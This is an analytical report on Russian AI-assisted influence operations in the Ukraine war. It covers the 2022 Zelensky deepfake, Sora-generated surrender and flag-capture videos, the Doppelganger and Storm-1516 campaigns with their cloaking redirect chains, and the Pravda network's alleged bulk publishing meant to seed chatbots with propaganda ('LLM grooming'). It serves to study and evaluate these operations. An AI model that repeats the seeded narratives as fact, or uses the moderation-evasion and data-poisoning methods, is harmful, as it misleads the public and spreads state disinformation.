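# Russian AI-enabled influence operations in the Ukraine war and whether they changed its course

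## The Zelensky surrender deepfake of March 2022 and later fake war videos

Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian state bodies, contractors and sympathisers have run influence operations alongside the fighting. An influence operation is an organised, usually disguised effort by a state or its agents to change what a foreign audience believes or does. In this war, the operations have mainly targeted Ukrainians' willingness to keep fighting and the willingness of Western publics and governments to keep supporting them. According to *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the front line, Vladimir Putin expects to win by advancing, however slowly, until he outlasts both Ukraine's ability to defend itself and the West's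 support for it. People who come to think Ukraine's defeat is certain have less reason to make sacrifices to prevent it.

Covert campaigns became more useful to Moscow after Western governments sanctioned RT and Sputnik, its best-known media outlets abroad. Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the London think tank RUSI, told BBC News that such campaigns offer a degree of deniability that the state outlets did not. RUSI lists the BBC piece as *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026).

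Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It mainly makes influence operations cheaper, because articles in several languages, copied voices and false faces no longer require translators, actors and editors. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. According to *Deepfakes as Digital Propaganda* (2024), an academic article on the Russian case, making one requires a home computer with a gaming graphics card but no deep technical expertise. Making a good one was harder, at least at first. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake*, guessed that only a few dozen people in the world could then make a truly convincing one.

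An influence operation can produce content, get people to see it, persuade some of them to believe it, and lead some believers to decide differently, as when a soldier surrenders, a voter switches party or a parliament holds back aid. Evidence that an operation achieved one of these doesn't show that it achieved the next. Researchers can count videos and, roughly, views, but they need surveys or experiments to establish belief, and decisions have many causes. Most claims that an operation "worked" therefore rest on output and views alone.

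One published way to grade operations is the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It has six categories:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either through one community on several platforms or through several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
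5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Investigators can apply the scale within hours because everything in it is publicly observable. But it only measures how far an operation spreads. Brookings, the think tank that published it, presented it in *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) as a way to gauge impact without measuring any change in the targets' behaviour. An operation can reach the top category by calling for violence, even if nobody commits any. A later critique, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, adds that the scale suits operations that seek mass attention but misses those that work through long relationships between fake personas and their targets, or through what AI models have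 absorbed.

### The fake of 16 March 2022

The Ukrainian government warned of a deepfake of its president two weeks before one appeared. On 2 March 2022 its Center for Strategic Communications and Information Security said on Facebook that Russia might release a video of Volodymyr Zelensky announcing surrender, and that viewers would find it almost impossible to tell from a real one. The American television station KGW reported the warning in *Ukraine warns Russia may deploy 'deepfake' of Zelenskyy surrendering*. *Russia will use deep fake about Ukraine's capitulation*, published by the Ukrainian media organisation IMI, described a broader scenario from another state body, the Center for Countering Disinformation, in which Russia would also invent a victory and cut off the internet. On 3 March military intelligence said such a fake would be meant to spread panic and persuade troops to give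 up. Its statement, quoted by Balachuk (2022) in *Russia may be working on Zelenskyy alleged surrender video*, added that Ukrainians had already stocked up on popcorn for the Russian "masterpiece".

The deepfake video appeared on 16 March. According to the *Russian War Report* by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, hackers took over the news ticker during a broadcast on the national channel Ukraine 24 and posted a message in Zelensky's name. It told Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons, and claimed that he had tried to take the Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv. The channel's statement, reproduced in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack*, blamed "enemy hackers" and said they had also broken into the "Today" website. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reports that the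 video appeared briefly on the station's website.

On the same day, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel called "Operational" posted the video as a file. DFRLab found from the metadata that the file was created two hours before the upload, which puts the channel close to the start of the video's spread but does not identify who made it. Users of VKontakte, the Russian counterpart of Facebook, shared the video, and copies reached Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. KHOU, a Houston television station, reported that the various versions had hundreds of thousands of views.

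Those viewers saw about a minute of Zelensky in a dark green shirt behind a white presidential podium. He seemed to say "This war is not worth dying for," as Metz words it in *Deepfakes are now trying to change the course of war*, and to advise his soldiers to go home to their families. The lips moved passably, but the body stayed almost still, the head did not fit the neck, the voice was gravelly and the accent was wrong. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake Zelenskyy video surfaces on compromised websites* (2022) points to eyelids that snap shut and open three seconds in, and describes the video as a composite of two images, one for the face and one for the background. The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy deepfake ridiculous yet historical* reports that an analyst at the verification firm Truepic would not say for certain whether the forger had used AI.

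Zelensky responded the same day with a short video. He called the messages a childish provocation, said Ukraine would not lay down its arms before victory, and suggested that the Russian soldiers go home instead. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the fake and alerted other platforms. YouTube and Twitter also removed it, though Twitter let users share it to expose it as fake.

Nobody has established who made the deepfake. The earlier warnings and the VKontakte traffic point towards Russia, and the station blamed the enemy, but no one in the Russian government has claimed responsibility. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* that they knew of no significant evidence of Russian state involvement.

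The fake probably reached at least Category Four on Nimmo's scale, since it spread across several platforms and into the mainstream media, first through the hack and then through journalists' reports. Much of that reporting debunked the fake, so the category is a poor guide to what the forger gained.

### Why it failed, and whether it caused panic

Most commentators attributed the deepfake's limited effect to its poor quality. DFRLab noted that Ukrainians ridiculed the picture and the sound. But the hack had given the video a trusted source, which most fakes lack, and Twomey and colleagues thought that a more realistic video delivered in the same way might have done more harm.

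Two weeks of warnings about a false surrender had also prepared people, including soldiers, to recognize the video as fake. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works on detecting manipulated media, told Michigan Public that the early warning and Zelensky's quick denial together slowed the fake's spread in the West. He was less sure about other parts of the world, where lower-quality copies might circulate with nobody to contradict them.

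The deepfake was also hard to believe because Zelensky had posted a string of informal videos by the third week of the war. To believe the fake, Ukrainians had to accept that he had fled Kyiv and was now reading a formal statement from a podium. Petra Mlejnková, a political scientist at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, judged that the video came too late to make much of an impression. Ukrainians would have had less reason to doubt a fake released in the first hours of the invasion, when few people knew where the president was.

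All four obstacles were present at once, so it is impossible to tell from this episode which was decisive. They also depended on working communications. The Center for Countering Disinformation feared a plan in which Russia would also cut the internet, and Zelensky's reply would then have reached far fewer people.

*Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War*, an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, states that the incident "caused panic". The sentence is labelled "AI generated", the page warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view, and no evidence accompanies the claim. Accounts from the time suggest otherwise. DFRLab found mockery, Hetzner and Kahn concluded that the fake fooled no one, and KHOU reported that it gained little traction. None of them describes a unit laying down its arms.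 These are observers' impressions, though, and nobody surveyed Ukrainian viewers that week. The clearest sign of belief that DFRLab recorded was in Russia, where some commenters supposed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind.

### Doubt about real videos

The fake may have done some harm by another route. Twomey and colleagues, most of them psychologists and computing researchers in Ireland, carried out the first academic study of deepfakes in this war. They searched Twitter for posts from the first seven months of 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". The search returned 4,869 tweets. After discarding bare news links, duplicates and other unusable posts they had 1,231 to read and sort by theme, 84% of them in English and the rest in German and French. (The paper dates the Zelensky fake to 14 March, and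 the authors' summary in The Conversation to 18 February, before the invasion; reports from the day itself put it on 16 March.)

In the study's sample, 60 tweets called genuine media a deepfake, while 11 correctly identified one. A frequent target was a real video of Putin in which a compression fault made his hand seem to pass through a microphone. The study classed 85 tweets as showing that fear of deepfakes was undermining trust in footage from the war, and 21 tweets called the war itself a deepfake. Officials made the same kind of mistake. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna said that a deepfake of Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, had tricked them on video calls, but two Russian pranksters had more probably reused clips of an old interview.

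This evidence about belief is limited. Every tweet in the sample already mentioned deepfakes, so the counts cannot show how common such doubts were among the public or whether they grew after 16 March. Twomey and colleagues excluded Ukrainian and Russian posts, partly on ethical grounds, so the study has no data on the people the forger was addressing. They argue that the warnings that helped defeat the Zelensky fake may also teach people to dismiss real videos, and they cite an experiment in which training against deepfakes cut participants' ability to recognise real media by 9%. Someone caught on camera can exploit this distrust by claiming the recording is fake, an advantage that lawyers and researchers call the "liar's dividend".

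### Surrendering and weeping soldiers

Forgers continued to impersonate prominent Ukrainians. In November 2023, a deepfake showed General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief, calling for Zelensky's overthrow. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels shared deepfakes of two members of parliament urging surrender and talks. The monitoring company NewsGuard counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The article plausibly suggests that such clips can create doubt without convincing everyone, but it doesn't measure this effect.

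The larger change came in the autumn of 2025, when the fakes began to show anonymous people. Russia was then concentrating much of its force on Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region. Dozens of AI-made videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping appeared on TikTok, Instagram, Telegram, Facebook and X, and drew millions of views before the platforms intervened, according to AFP reporting summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of "surrendering" Ukrainian soldiers* (2025). On 5 November an X user presented such clips as proof that thousands of Ukrainians were surrendering in the city. Malashenko (2025), in *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk*, found a video generator's watermark on them, and Ukraine denied any mass surrender.

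The generator was Sora, which the American company OpenAI built to turn written descriptions into video. NBC News' *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray Ukrainian soldiers in peril* examined 21 clips and found the Sora 2 logo on at least half. Other errors took more knowledge to catch. One tearful conscript gave his age as 23, but DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025) points out that Ukraine conscripts nobody under 25.

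The soldiers in the later videos were mostly invented, so there was usually no real person to issue the kind of quick denial that helped in 2022. The exception was Alexei Gubanov, an exiled Russian YouTuber whose face someone had put on a sobbing soldier. He disowned the clip and complained that "a lot of people believe this", according to the AFP report that Prothom Alo carried as *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers*, by the Georgian fact-checkers at Myth Detector, likewise describes Facebook users who thought the scenes were real even though the Sora logo was visible. It is unknown how many people believed the videos, or whether any of them were Ukrainian soldiers or their families. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation noticed captions in foreign languages and signs of coordination,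 as UNN reported in *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading*. This suggests that the uploaders were aiming at audiences abroad at least as much as at the soldiers in Pokrovsk. Polls of Ukrainian morale are a better test of the videos' effect in Ukraine than view counts.

### Captures that did not happen

In June 2026 forgers began using AI to fake videos of Russian troops holding places they had not taken. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least 35 suspect videos between 1 June and 30 August, 8 of them in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Detection software marked at least 10 of them, with high confidence, as altered. The institute thinks the true number is higher because the software misses alterations that a trained eye can see.

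The method exploits the way outside analysts map the front. They match buildings and roads in a video to satellite images, and treat a soldier raising a flag at a known spot as evidence of control. Since at least September 2025, Russian commanders had been sending men to slip into settlements and wave flags for the camera. With AI, a forger can insert a soldier with a flag into real footage of the village, so the location checks out without anyone having to go there. The insertions are often badly made. In a video of Bilyi Kolodiaz in the Kharkiv region, the soldier was far too large and then vanished, and in one of Mykolaipillia in Donetsk, the flag melted into a roof. The detection software traced clips to Sora and to Seedance, a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance.

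The institute describes the fakery as "a grassroots effort" by several war bloggers and some army units, but elsewhere in the same report as part of a deliberate campaign to make Russian victory look inevitable. Both descriptions can be true if units make fakes for their own reasons and the state then uses them, and some evidence supports this. One blogger credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade, which its own army had already investigated for exaggerated reports, with capturing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres ahead of the real front. The Defence Ministry reposted several clips, but no order from above has come to light.

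The closest thing to evidence of an effect abroad concerns Kostiantynivka, a city in Donetsk. On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting at which he greatly overstated Russian gains there, and at least four suspect flag videos appeared that day and the next. On 4 July he stressed the city's "seizure" in a call with President Donald Trump, according to Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov. This shows that Putin used the claim, but not that Trump believed it, and Putin could have made it without any video.

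The better evidence of changed decisions comes from inside the Russian army. In October field commanders reported the capture of Dobropillia, another Donetsk city, and Putin announced it. The Defence Ministry circulated a video of a soldier waving a flag from a window, in which the flag abruptly switches the edge it hangs from. Nearly three weeks later Ukrainian troops still held their lines in the city, the Financial Times reported on 9 November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). An unnamed source told the newspaper that a colonel's boast is passed to a general, then to the General Staff and then to Putin, whose staff order troops to hold the supposedly captured place and take the next one. A Russian war blogger made a similar complaint about falsified reports, according to Rydman's Finnish article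 *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (2026), whose headline refers to soldiers being sent into a bloodbath.

If these accounts are right, the fakes have misled Russian commanders and led to Russian deaths. It is harder to say how much of that is due to AI. Russian officers were sending their superiors what bloggers call "pretty reports" before they had video generators, and a false report doesn't need a video. Russian claims certainly far exceed the actual gains. Pressorg24's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* reports that Putin said in September that his forces had taken 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year, while analysts cited by the Financial Times put the figure at 1,500 at most and the Institute for the Study of War put the net gain for January to October at 119.

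The practice continued into the winter. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that on 15 November a blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka, which the institute cited as AI-doctored. Some Russian generals have reportedly punished such fakes. A Russian source claimed in July that the commander of the northern force had dismissed a regiment's commander over the Bilyi Kolodiaz video. In early December the military analyst Rob Lee reported that another regiment commander, near Dobropillia, had been removed, a case described in *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). The institute's analysts could not tell whether that dismissal, if it happened, was a single case or the start of a wider effort against false reporting.

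## The Doppelganger and Storm-1516 campaigns against Western support for Ukraine

Two long-running campaigns have mainly targeted the publics and politicians of the countries that arm Ukraine. Doppelganger, active since 2022, copies the websites of real news outlets and fills them with false articles. Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for an operation active since 2023, stages or generates false scandals and spreads them through fake news sites and paid or friendly accounts.

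### How Doppelganger works

The Kremlin directed Doppelganger. The FBI says Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of Putin's Presidential Administration, led the first planning meeting in April 2022. According to dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), he wanted to create a "nuclear psychosis" in the West, and by the end of June the campaign was running in Germany, Italy and Britain. The contractor was the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm headed by Ilya Gambashidze, which worked with a second company, Structura. Sofia Zakharova, an official in the same administration, supervises them. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) report in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that in leaked chats she handles the money and once waits for approval from "SVK", Kiriyenko's initials.

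SDA staff began with a written brief, and many briefs started from something true. One, written for French readers in the last days of 2023, cited a real magazine article about a UNICEF report and stated that more than 2,000 children were sleeping on the streets, 22% more than a year earlier. It concluded that France was neglecting them to back Ukraine on America's behalf. Five Facebook advertisements based on the brief reached over 180,000 French users in January, according to *Influence by Design*, a study of the SDA's advertising by Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025). Other stories were invented for particular audiences. A false report that Germany's foreign minister had proposed police raids on every mosque in the country was aimed at residents of Turkish background.

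The operators publish the false article on a clone of a real news site. The clone's address contains the outlet's name but has an unfamiliar ending. They then have to bring readers to it while hiding the link's destination from the platforms. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a four-stage route. The link in the post opens a throwaway domain, which sends the visitor to a cloaking page (a page that can show moderators something harmless), then to a redirect server, and finally to the clone. If a platform blocks the first link, the operators can replace it and keep the clone online. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, had already documented two-stage redirects.

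The SDA spread some of the links through Facebook advertisements, which it bought through fake pages and didn't declare as political. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, observed that one group of X accounts published the posts and another amplified them. The method was still in use in October 2026, when more than 50 accounts posing as Israelis and French voters posted once each. Over 1,000 accounts created in bulk then quoted those posts without comment under popular threads by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Alethea estimates that this produced 150,000 quote-posts in three days and that the original posts drew little authentic engagement.

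The SDA's network also sought out real people. *Revealed* (Cristo, 2026) uses hacked data to identify hundreds of Russia-friendly Western commentators approached by RRN, a news site linked to Doppelganger.

### Where AI came in

The SDA was already fast when much of its work was still manual. The leaked files contain 452 cartoons by its own artists. Bouchaud and colleagues matched 76 of them to 360 advertisements and found that 68% had gone from drawing to advertisement in less than a week, a few on the same day. On 14 November 2023 an artist finished a cartoon of German taxpayers throwing money into a grave marked "Ukrainian Army", and German Facebook users were seeing it by the 17th.

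ChatGPT appears in the minutes of a June 2023 staff meeting as a way to make memes and cartoons in the style of Monet or Kandinsky. Late that year, Recorded Future judged that Doppelganger was probably using generative AI to write articles.

In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI reported closing accounts that belonged to five operations, two of them Russian. Doppelganger's operators used OpenAI's models to write comments in five languages, translate and edit articles, write headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts. The second Russian group, which OpenAI named Bad Grammar, used them to write short political comments and debug the code of a bot that posted on Telegram. OpenAI rated none of the five operations above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, meaning it judged that none had reached a real audience beyond its own network.

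Since then the SDA has planned more ambitious uses of AI. A list of projects for 2026 includes "AI News", which is meant to post hundreds of videos for France across six social networks. But the SDA was still paying people to do jobs that generative AI is supposed to replace. When Britain extended its sanctions in May 2026, it named 49 people at the firm, including writers, translators and video makers.

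### How the SDA measured success

Most of what outsiders know about the SDA's own view of its work comes from leaks. In the first, in 2024, Süddeutsche Zeitung and Delfi Estonia obtained more than 3,000 documents and files. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a leaked video in the style of a film trailer, in which Gambashidze, wearing a camouflage hoodie with "Russian Ideological Troops" on the sleeve, takes off his sunglasses and sits down at a computer. Text about 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks flashes up on the screen.

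According to one internal table, the SDA produced nearly 40,000 pieces of content between January and April 2024, most of them social media posts. To measure impact rather than output, staff looked at the work of fact-checkers. In one undated note, they started from Meta's figures on misinformation in Europe in early 2023, picked one fact-checking organisation each in France, Italy, Germany and Spain, and calculated what share of its published checks dealt with SDA material. This method counts a fake as a success if a fact-checker found it, even if no voter read it. Staff concluded from the results that the French and German campaigns were succeeding and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain.

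The advertising records are better evidence, because Facebook produced the numbers. Bouchaud and colleagues had 480 screenshots of Facebook's advertising dashboard from May to July 2022, which together show at least 15.2 million impressions, 74,000 clicks and $48,000 in spending, or about 65 cents a click. In one screenshot, an account called Lada Len spent $321.90 to reach 71,677 users in Italy and got 222 clicks, or about $1.45 a click.

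No such records exist for the period after the European Union sanctioned the SDA in July 2023, so the researchers applied the 2022 averages, $3.22 per thousand accounts reached and a click rate of 0.57%, to some 8,000 advertisements they had found in Meta's public library. Their summary gives over 123,000 clicks for at least $338,000, or about $2.75 a click. Their main text gives 192,000 clicks for $330,616, or $1.72 a click, and they don't explain the difference. Both results are less reliable than the 2022 figure of 65 cents, and neither is really a price per click, since the spending covers all the advertisements but the main text's click estimate covers only those with a link.

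Even an exact count of clicks would show only how often a person or program opened a link. A click can come from a moderator, a researcher, an opponent or a reader who already agreed, and it doesn't show that the visitor read the page or changed their mind about Ukraine. And 192,000 clicks is not a large number for fourteen months of advertising in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, which together have around 250 million inhabitants.

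### The dispute over the files

Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was among the first outsiders to study the leaked documents. In his essay *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, discussed in a Lawfare podcast (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), he argued that the SDA exaggerated its results to the officials who paid it. Gambashidze had an incentive to do so because his income depended on these officials, who couldn't easily check how Germans reacted to a cartoon but could be shown press clippings.

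In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) analysed the same leak at Lund University and criticised much of other researchers' work on the campaign. They agree with Rid that some Western analyses overrated Doppelganger's impact, but they also find that Western countermeasures did not have the intended effects because the SDA used them to strengthen its own position. They write that "being discovered is success", in a passage quoted in onepercentrule's *Weapons of Mass Confusion*.

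The two readings are compatible, because a firm can fail to persuade Germans and still convince the Kremlin, which paid it, that its work is effective. Pamment and Tsurtsumia add that a researcher who publishes an alarming report on a weak campaign may help the firm win funding for the next one.

Their finding on countermeasures probably holds better for publicity than for blocking. In June 2024 the SDA's minutes recorded that political advertising on Facebook in Germany was "100% disabled", though loopholes remained in France, Italy and Poland. Staff discussed replacing the cloned sites with pictures without links, and mixing harmless material in with the politics ("our content is cats"). The team seems to have been losing a channel it had relied on. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review for NATO's strategic communications centre, likewise finds that removing content and accounts can reduce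 the short-term spread of such material and raise its producers' costs, though the evidence is limited.

The 2024 hack had a different effect from fact-checking because it brought Gambashidze under suspicion. After the leak, Zakharova drew up questions for him, asking why he had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service. Another user of the chat system later told her how often he was in the office.

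The Russian investigative outlet The Insider obtained another set of hacked correspondence and reported on it in October in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026). In the correspondence, Gambashidze tells the Presidential Administration that Doppelganger has become the only way to influence the Western public without the label "Russian propaganda", and that its messages are entering Western citizens' view of the world. Lyndell concludes that the team has had "more failures than successes". The journalist based this judgement on the operators' papers, and nobody has checked it against surveys of the people they targeted. But unlike the operators, Lyndell has no reason to flatter the SDA.

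One of the hacked folders illustrates the flattery, because in it the SDA may have claimed other groups' successes as its own. The folder, titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group" and intended for the Presidential Administration, contains press reports and debunkings. It includes the false story of Zelensky's yachts, which Lyndell therefore credits to Doppelganger, but the story ran on DC Weekly, a site that belonged to Storm-1516. The folder also includes coverage of the Stars of David that vandals painted on Paris buildings in 2023. A source in the Presidential Administration attributed the graffiti to agents of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, and the SDA's known part was to circulate the photographs, according to gnidaproject in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*.

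### How Storm-1516 works

Doppelganger borrows the name of a trusted newspaper, while Storm-1516 puts more effort into the story. It starts with a supposed witness or document, such as a video in which an actor or an AI-generated face or voice makes an accusation. An obscure or invented outlet reports the accusation as news, sometimes after it has passed through media in West Africa, Turkey, India or Egypt. Influencers with large followings then repeat it and, in the best case for the operators, a politician does too. At each step the claim gets further from its origin, and the person repeating it can sincerely cite someone else.

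On 4 June 2025, someone uploaded a video that imitated a report by the Saudi-based network Al Arabiya and falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper. Russian Telegram channels shared it the next day, as did Jim Ferguson, a former parliamentary candidate for Britain's Brexit Party, whose post drew about 2 million views. By 9 June the operators behind the hoax had written an internal report on its success, which RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* examined after it leaked. They estimated that the material could have reached 86 million views, including more than 10 million from 19 "project contractors" who shared it abroad. RFE/RL could not verify the totals. The two large posts it found still online had about 3.5 million views between them.

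RFE/RL links this hoax to the SDA, while gnidaproject, which tracks Storm-1516, is certain that Storm-1516's own team wrote the report. Laine and colleagues warn that many of the leaked files have no clear author. The evidence that the report reached Zakharova seems solid, so the same Kremlin office was at least receiving results from both campaigns.

John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine who lives in Russia and founded DC Weekly, ran the fake outlets for a time. The US Treasury stated that a GRU unit paid for an AI server and a network of about 100 websites through a Moscow think tank and its helpers in the United States. gnidaproject takes the reference to helpers to mean Dougan, and says he ran the fake news sites from late 2023 until at least late 2024. It found no clear evidence that he ran any after that, though his voice narrates one of Storm-1516's campaigns. Since 2025 the group has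 mostly set up a disposable website for each story, and has built larger networks only for major efforts such as elections.

### What AI did for DC Weekly

DC Weekly is a rare example of a propaganda site that switched to AI on a known date and whose articles researchers could retrieve nearly in full. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from RT and the American right-wing site The Gateway Pundit. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still came from elsewhere, now largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One article posted that day carried a notice saying it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

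Other slips exposed the operators' instructions. Notes left at the foot of articles mention a critical stance on American backing for the war, a cynical tone towards NATO, and a slant in favour of Republicans. The operators also had the model score incoming stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite. Most of the articles were filler, meant to make the site look like a working newspaper so that the occasional invented story about Ukrainian corruption would appear to come from a respectable outlet.

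The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch to AI. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before the slowdown. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

Individual articles also became more mixed in topic. For each article, the researchers estimated the shares of 28 topics and computed the entropy of the mix, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and a more even mixture scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%. Because this measures the mix within each article, it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

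In a second test, the researchers used a language model to rate how strongly articles from June and October 2023 matched particular subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have caused much of this change by itself, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. It is unclear whether the operators wanted more crime stories or simply got them along with the new sources.

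Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by showing American adults articles about the war, ten drawn at random from each period. They kept 880 participants in the analysis. Participants rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the website's credibility on scales from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement compared with people who had not read them. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility were practically the same for both periods, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

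This result, often summarised as AI propaganda being "equally persuasive", means that the operators more than doubled their output without a detectable loss of quality. It doesn't show that AI made the articles more convincing. Nor does it compare a machine and a human writing the same piece, because the two sets of articles came from different sources. The survey gave paid participants an article and questioned them straight afterwards, so it did not test the hardest step for a site like DC Weekly, which is getting anyone to read it. Wack and colleagues did not measure whether the effect lasted a week, or whether it changed anybody's vote or view of military aid.

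### The scale in 2026

By 2026 Storm-1516 had shifted heavily to video. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 of its AI-generated videos in one quarter. NewsGuard found that 34 false claims about France and Germany had drawn 274 million views on X.

The release of a thousand videos in three months may reflect low production costs more than demand. The 274 million views are a better measure of audience size, but still an imperfect one. X records a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so it can count the same person many times, including someone who scrolled straight past. Automated accounts can also inflate the total. The figure gives little indication of where viewers live, and a claim about Germany puts no pressure on Berlin if it circulates mostly among Americans who already dislike the German government. An average of 8 million views can also result from one or two large successes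 and thirty failures.

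## The Pravda network and the claim that it feeds propaganda to chatbots

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year that almost nobody opens, whereas Storm-1516's videos at least appear on many screens. Many researchers believe that the network's real target is chatbots. There is much more evidence on whether this works than on whether the operators intend it.

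### The network

VIGINUM, the French agency that detects foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites. The oldest date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news, such as sports and festivals, for towns in Russia and Ukraine. During 2022 the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities. In June 2023 they launched five with "pravda" in the address, for readers in France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States. (*Pravda* is Russian for "truth", and several real newspapers outside the network use the name.)

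Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates them where necessary and publishes them on the sites day and night. The sites do no reporting of their own. The translation is careless, and one French page turned the surname of the former foreign minister Catherine Colonna into "the Column". The first five pravda sites published 152,464 articles in under three months.

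VIGINUM later named the operator as TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) supports this by citing the company's logo on archived pages of two early sites. This evidence identifies the company and its directors, but not who commissions or pays for the work.

The network's output is also less certain than the usual figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 suggests. That figure comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The project counted what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025 and scaled the result up to the whole network and a full year. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, more than half of them on the Serbian-language site. The sample did not include the site aimed at the United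 States, which published 3,474 in a similar period. The 3.6 million figure is therefore a rough annual rate for early 2025, not a count for 2024, and is probably too low. Many of the articles are copies of one another on different sites. NewsGuard's more recent figure is 6.3 million articles in 2025, on a network of nearly 300 active sites.

Few people read the Pravda network's sites. The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. The American Sunlight Project found 67 Telegram channels linked to the network, with a median of eight subscribers. The network's 12 working X accounts all followed each other.

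### The case for an audience of machines

The American Sunlight Project inferred from these figures that the network's main audience is probably the automated programs that index pages for search engines or collect text for training AI. It called the technique LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI that runs chatbots) will absorb or cite it. The sites had no search box, pictures overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. The researchers reasoned that operators who wanted human readers would have fixed these problems and spent money on marketing, as RT does.

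John Mark Dougan, who ran fake news sites for Storm-1516, made the best-known statement supporting the theory. At a round table in Moscow on 27 January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), Russian officials were in the audience. The remark is good evidence that propagandists in Moscow were discussing the idea, but weaker evidence about the Pravda network, because Dougan is known for a different operation and spoke a year and a half after the pravda sites opened.

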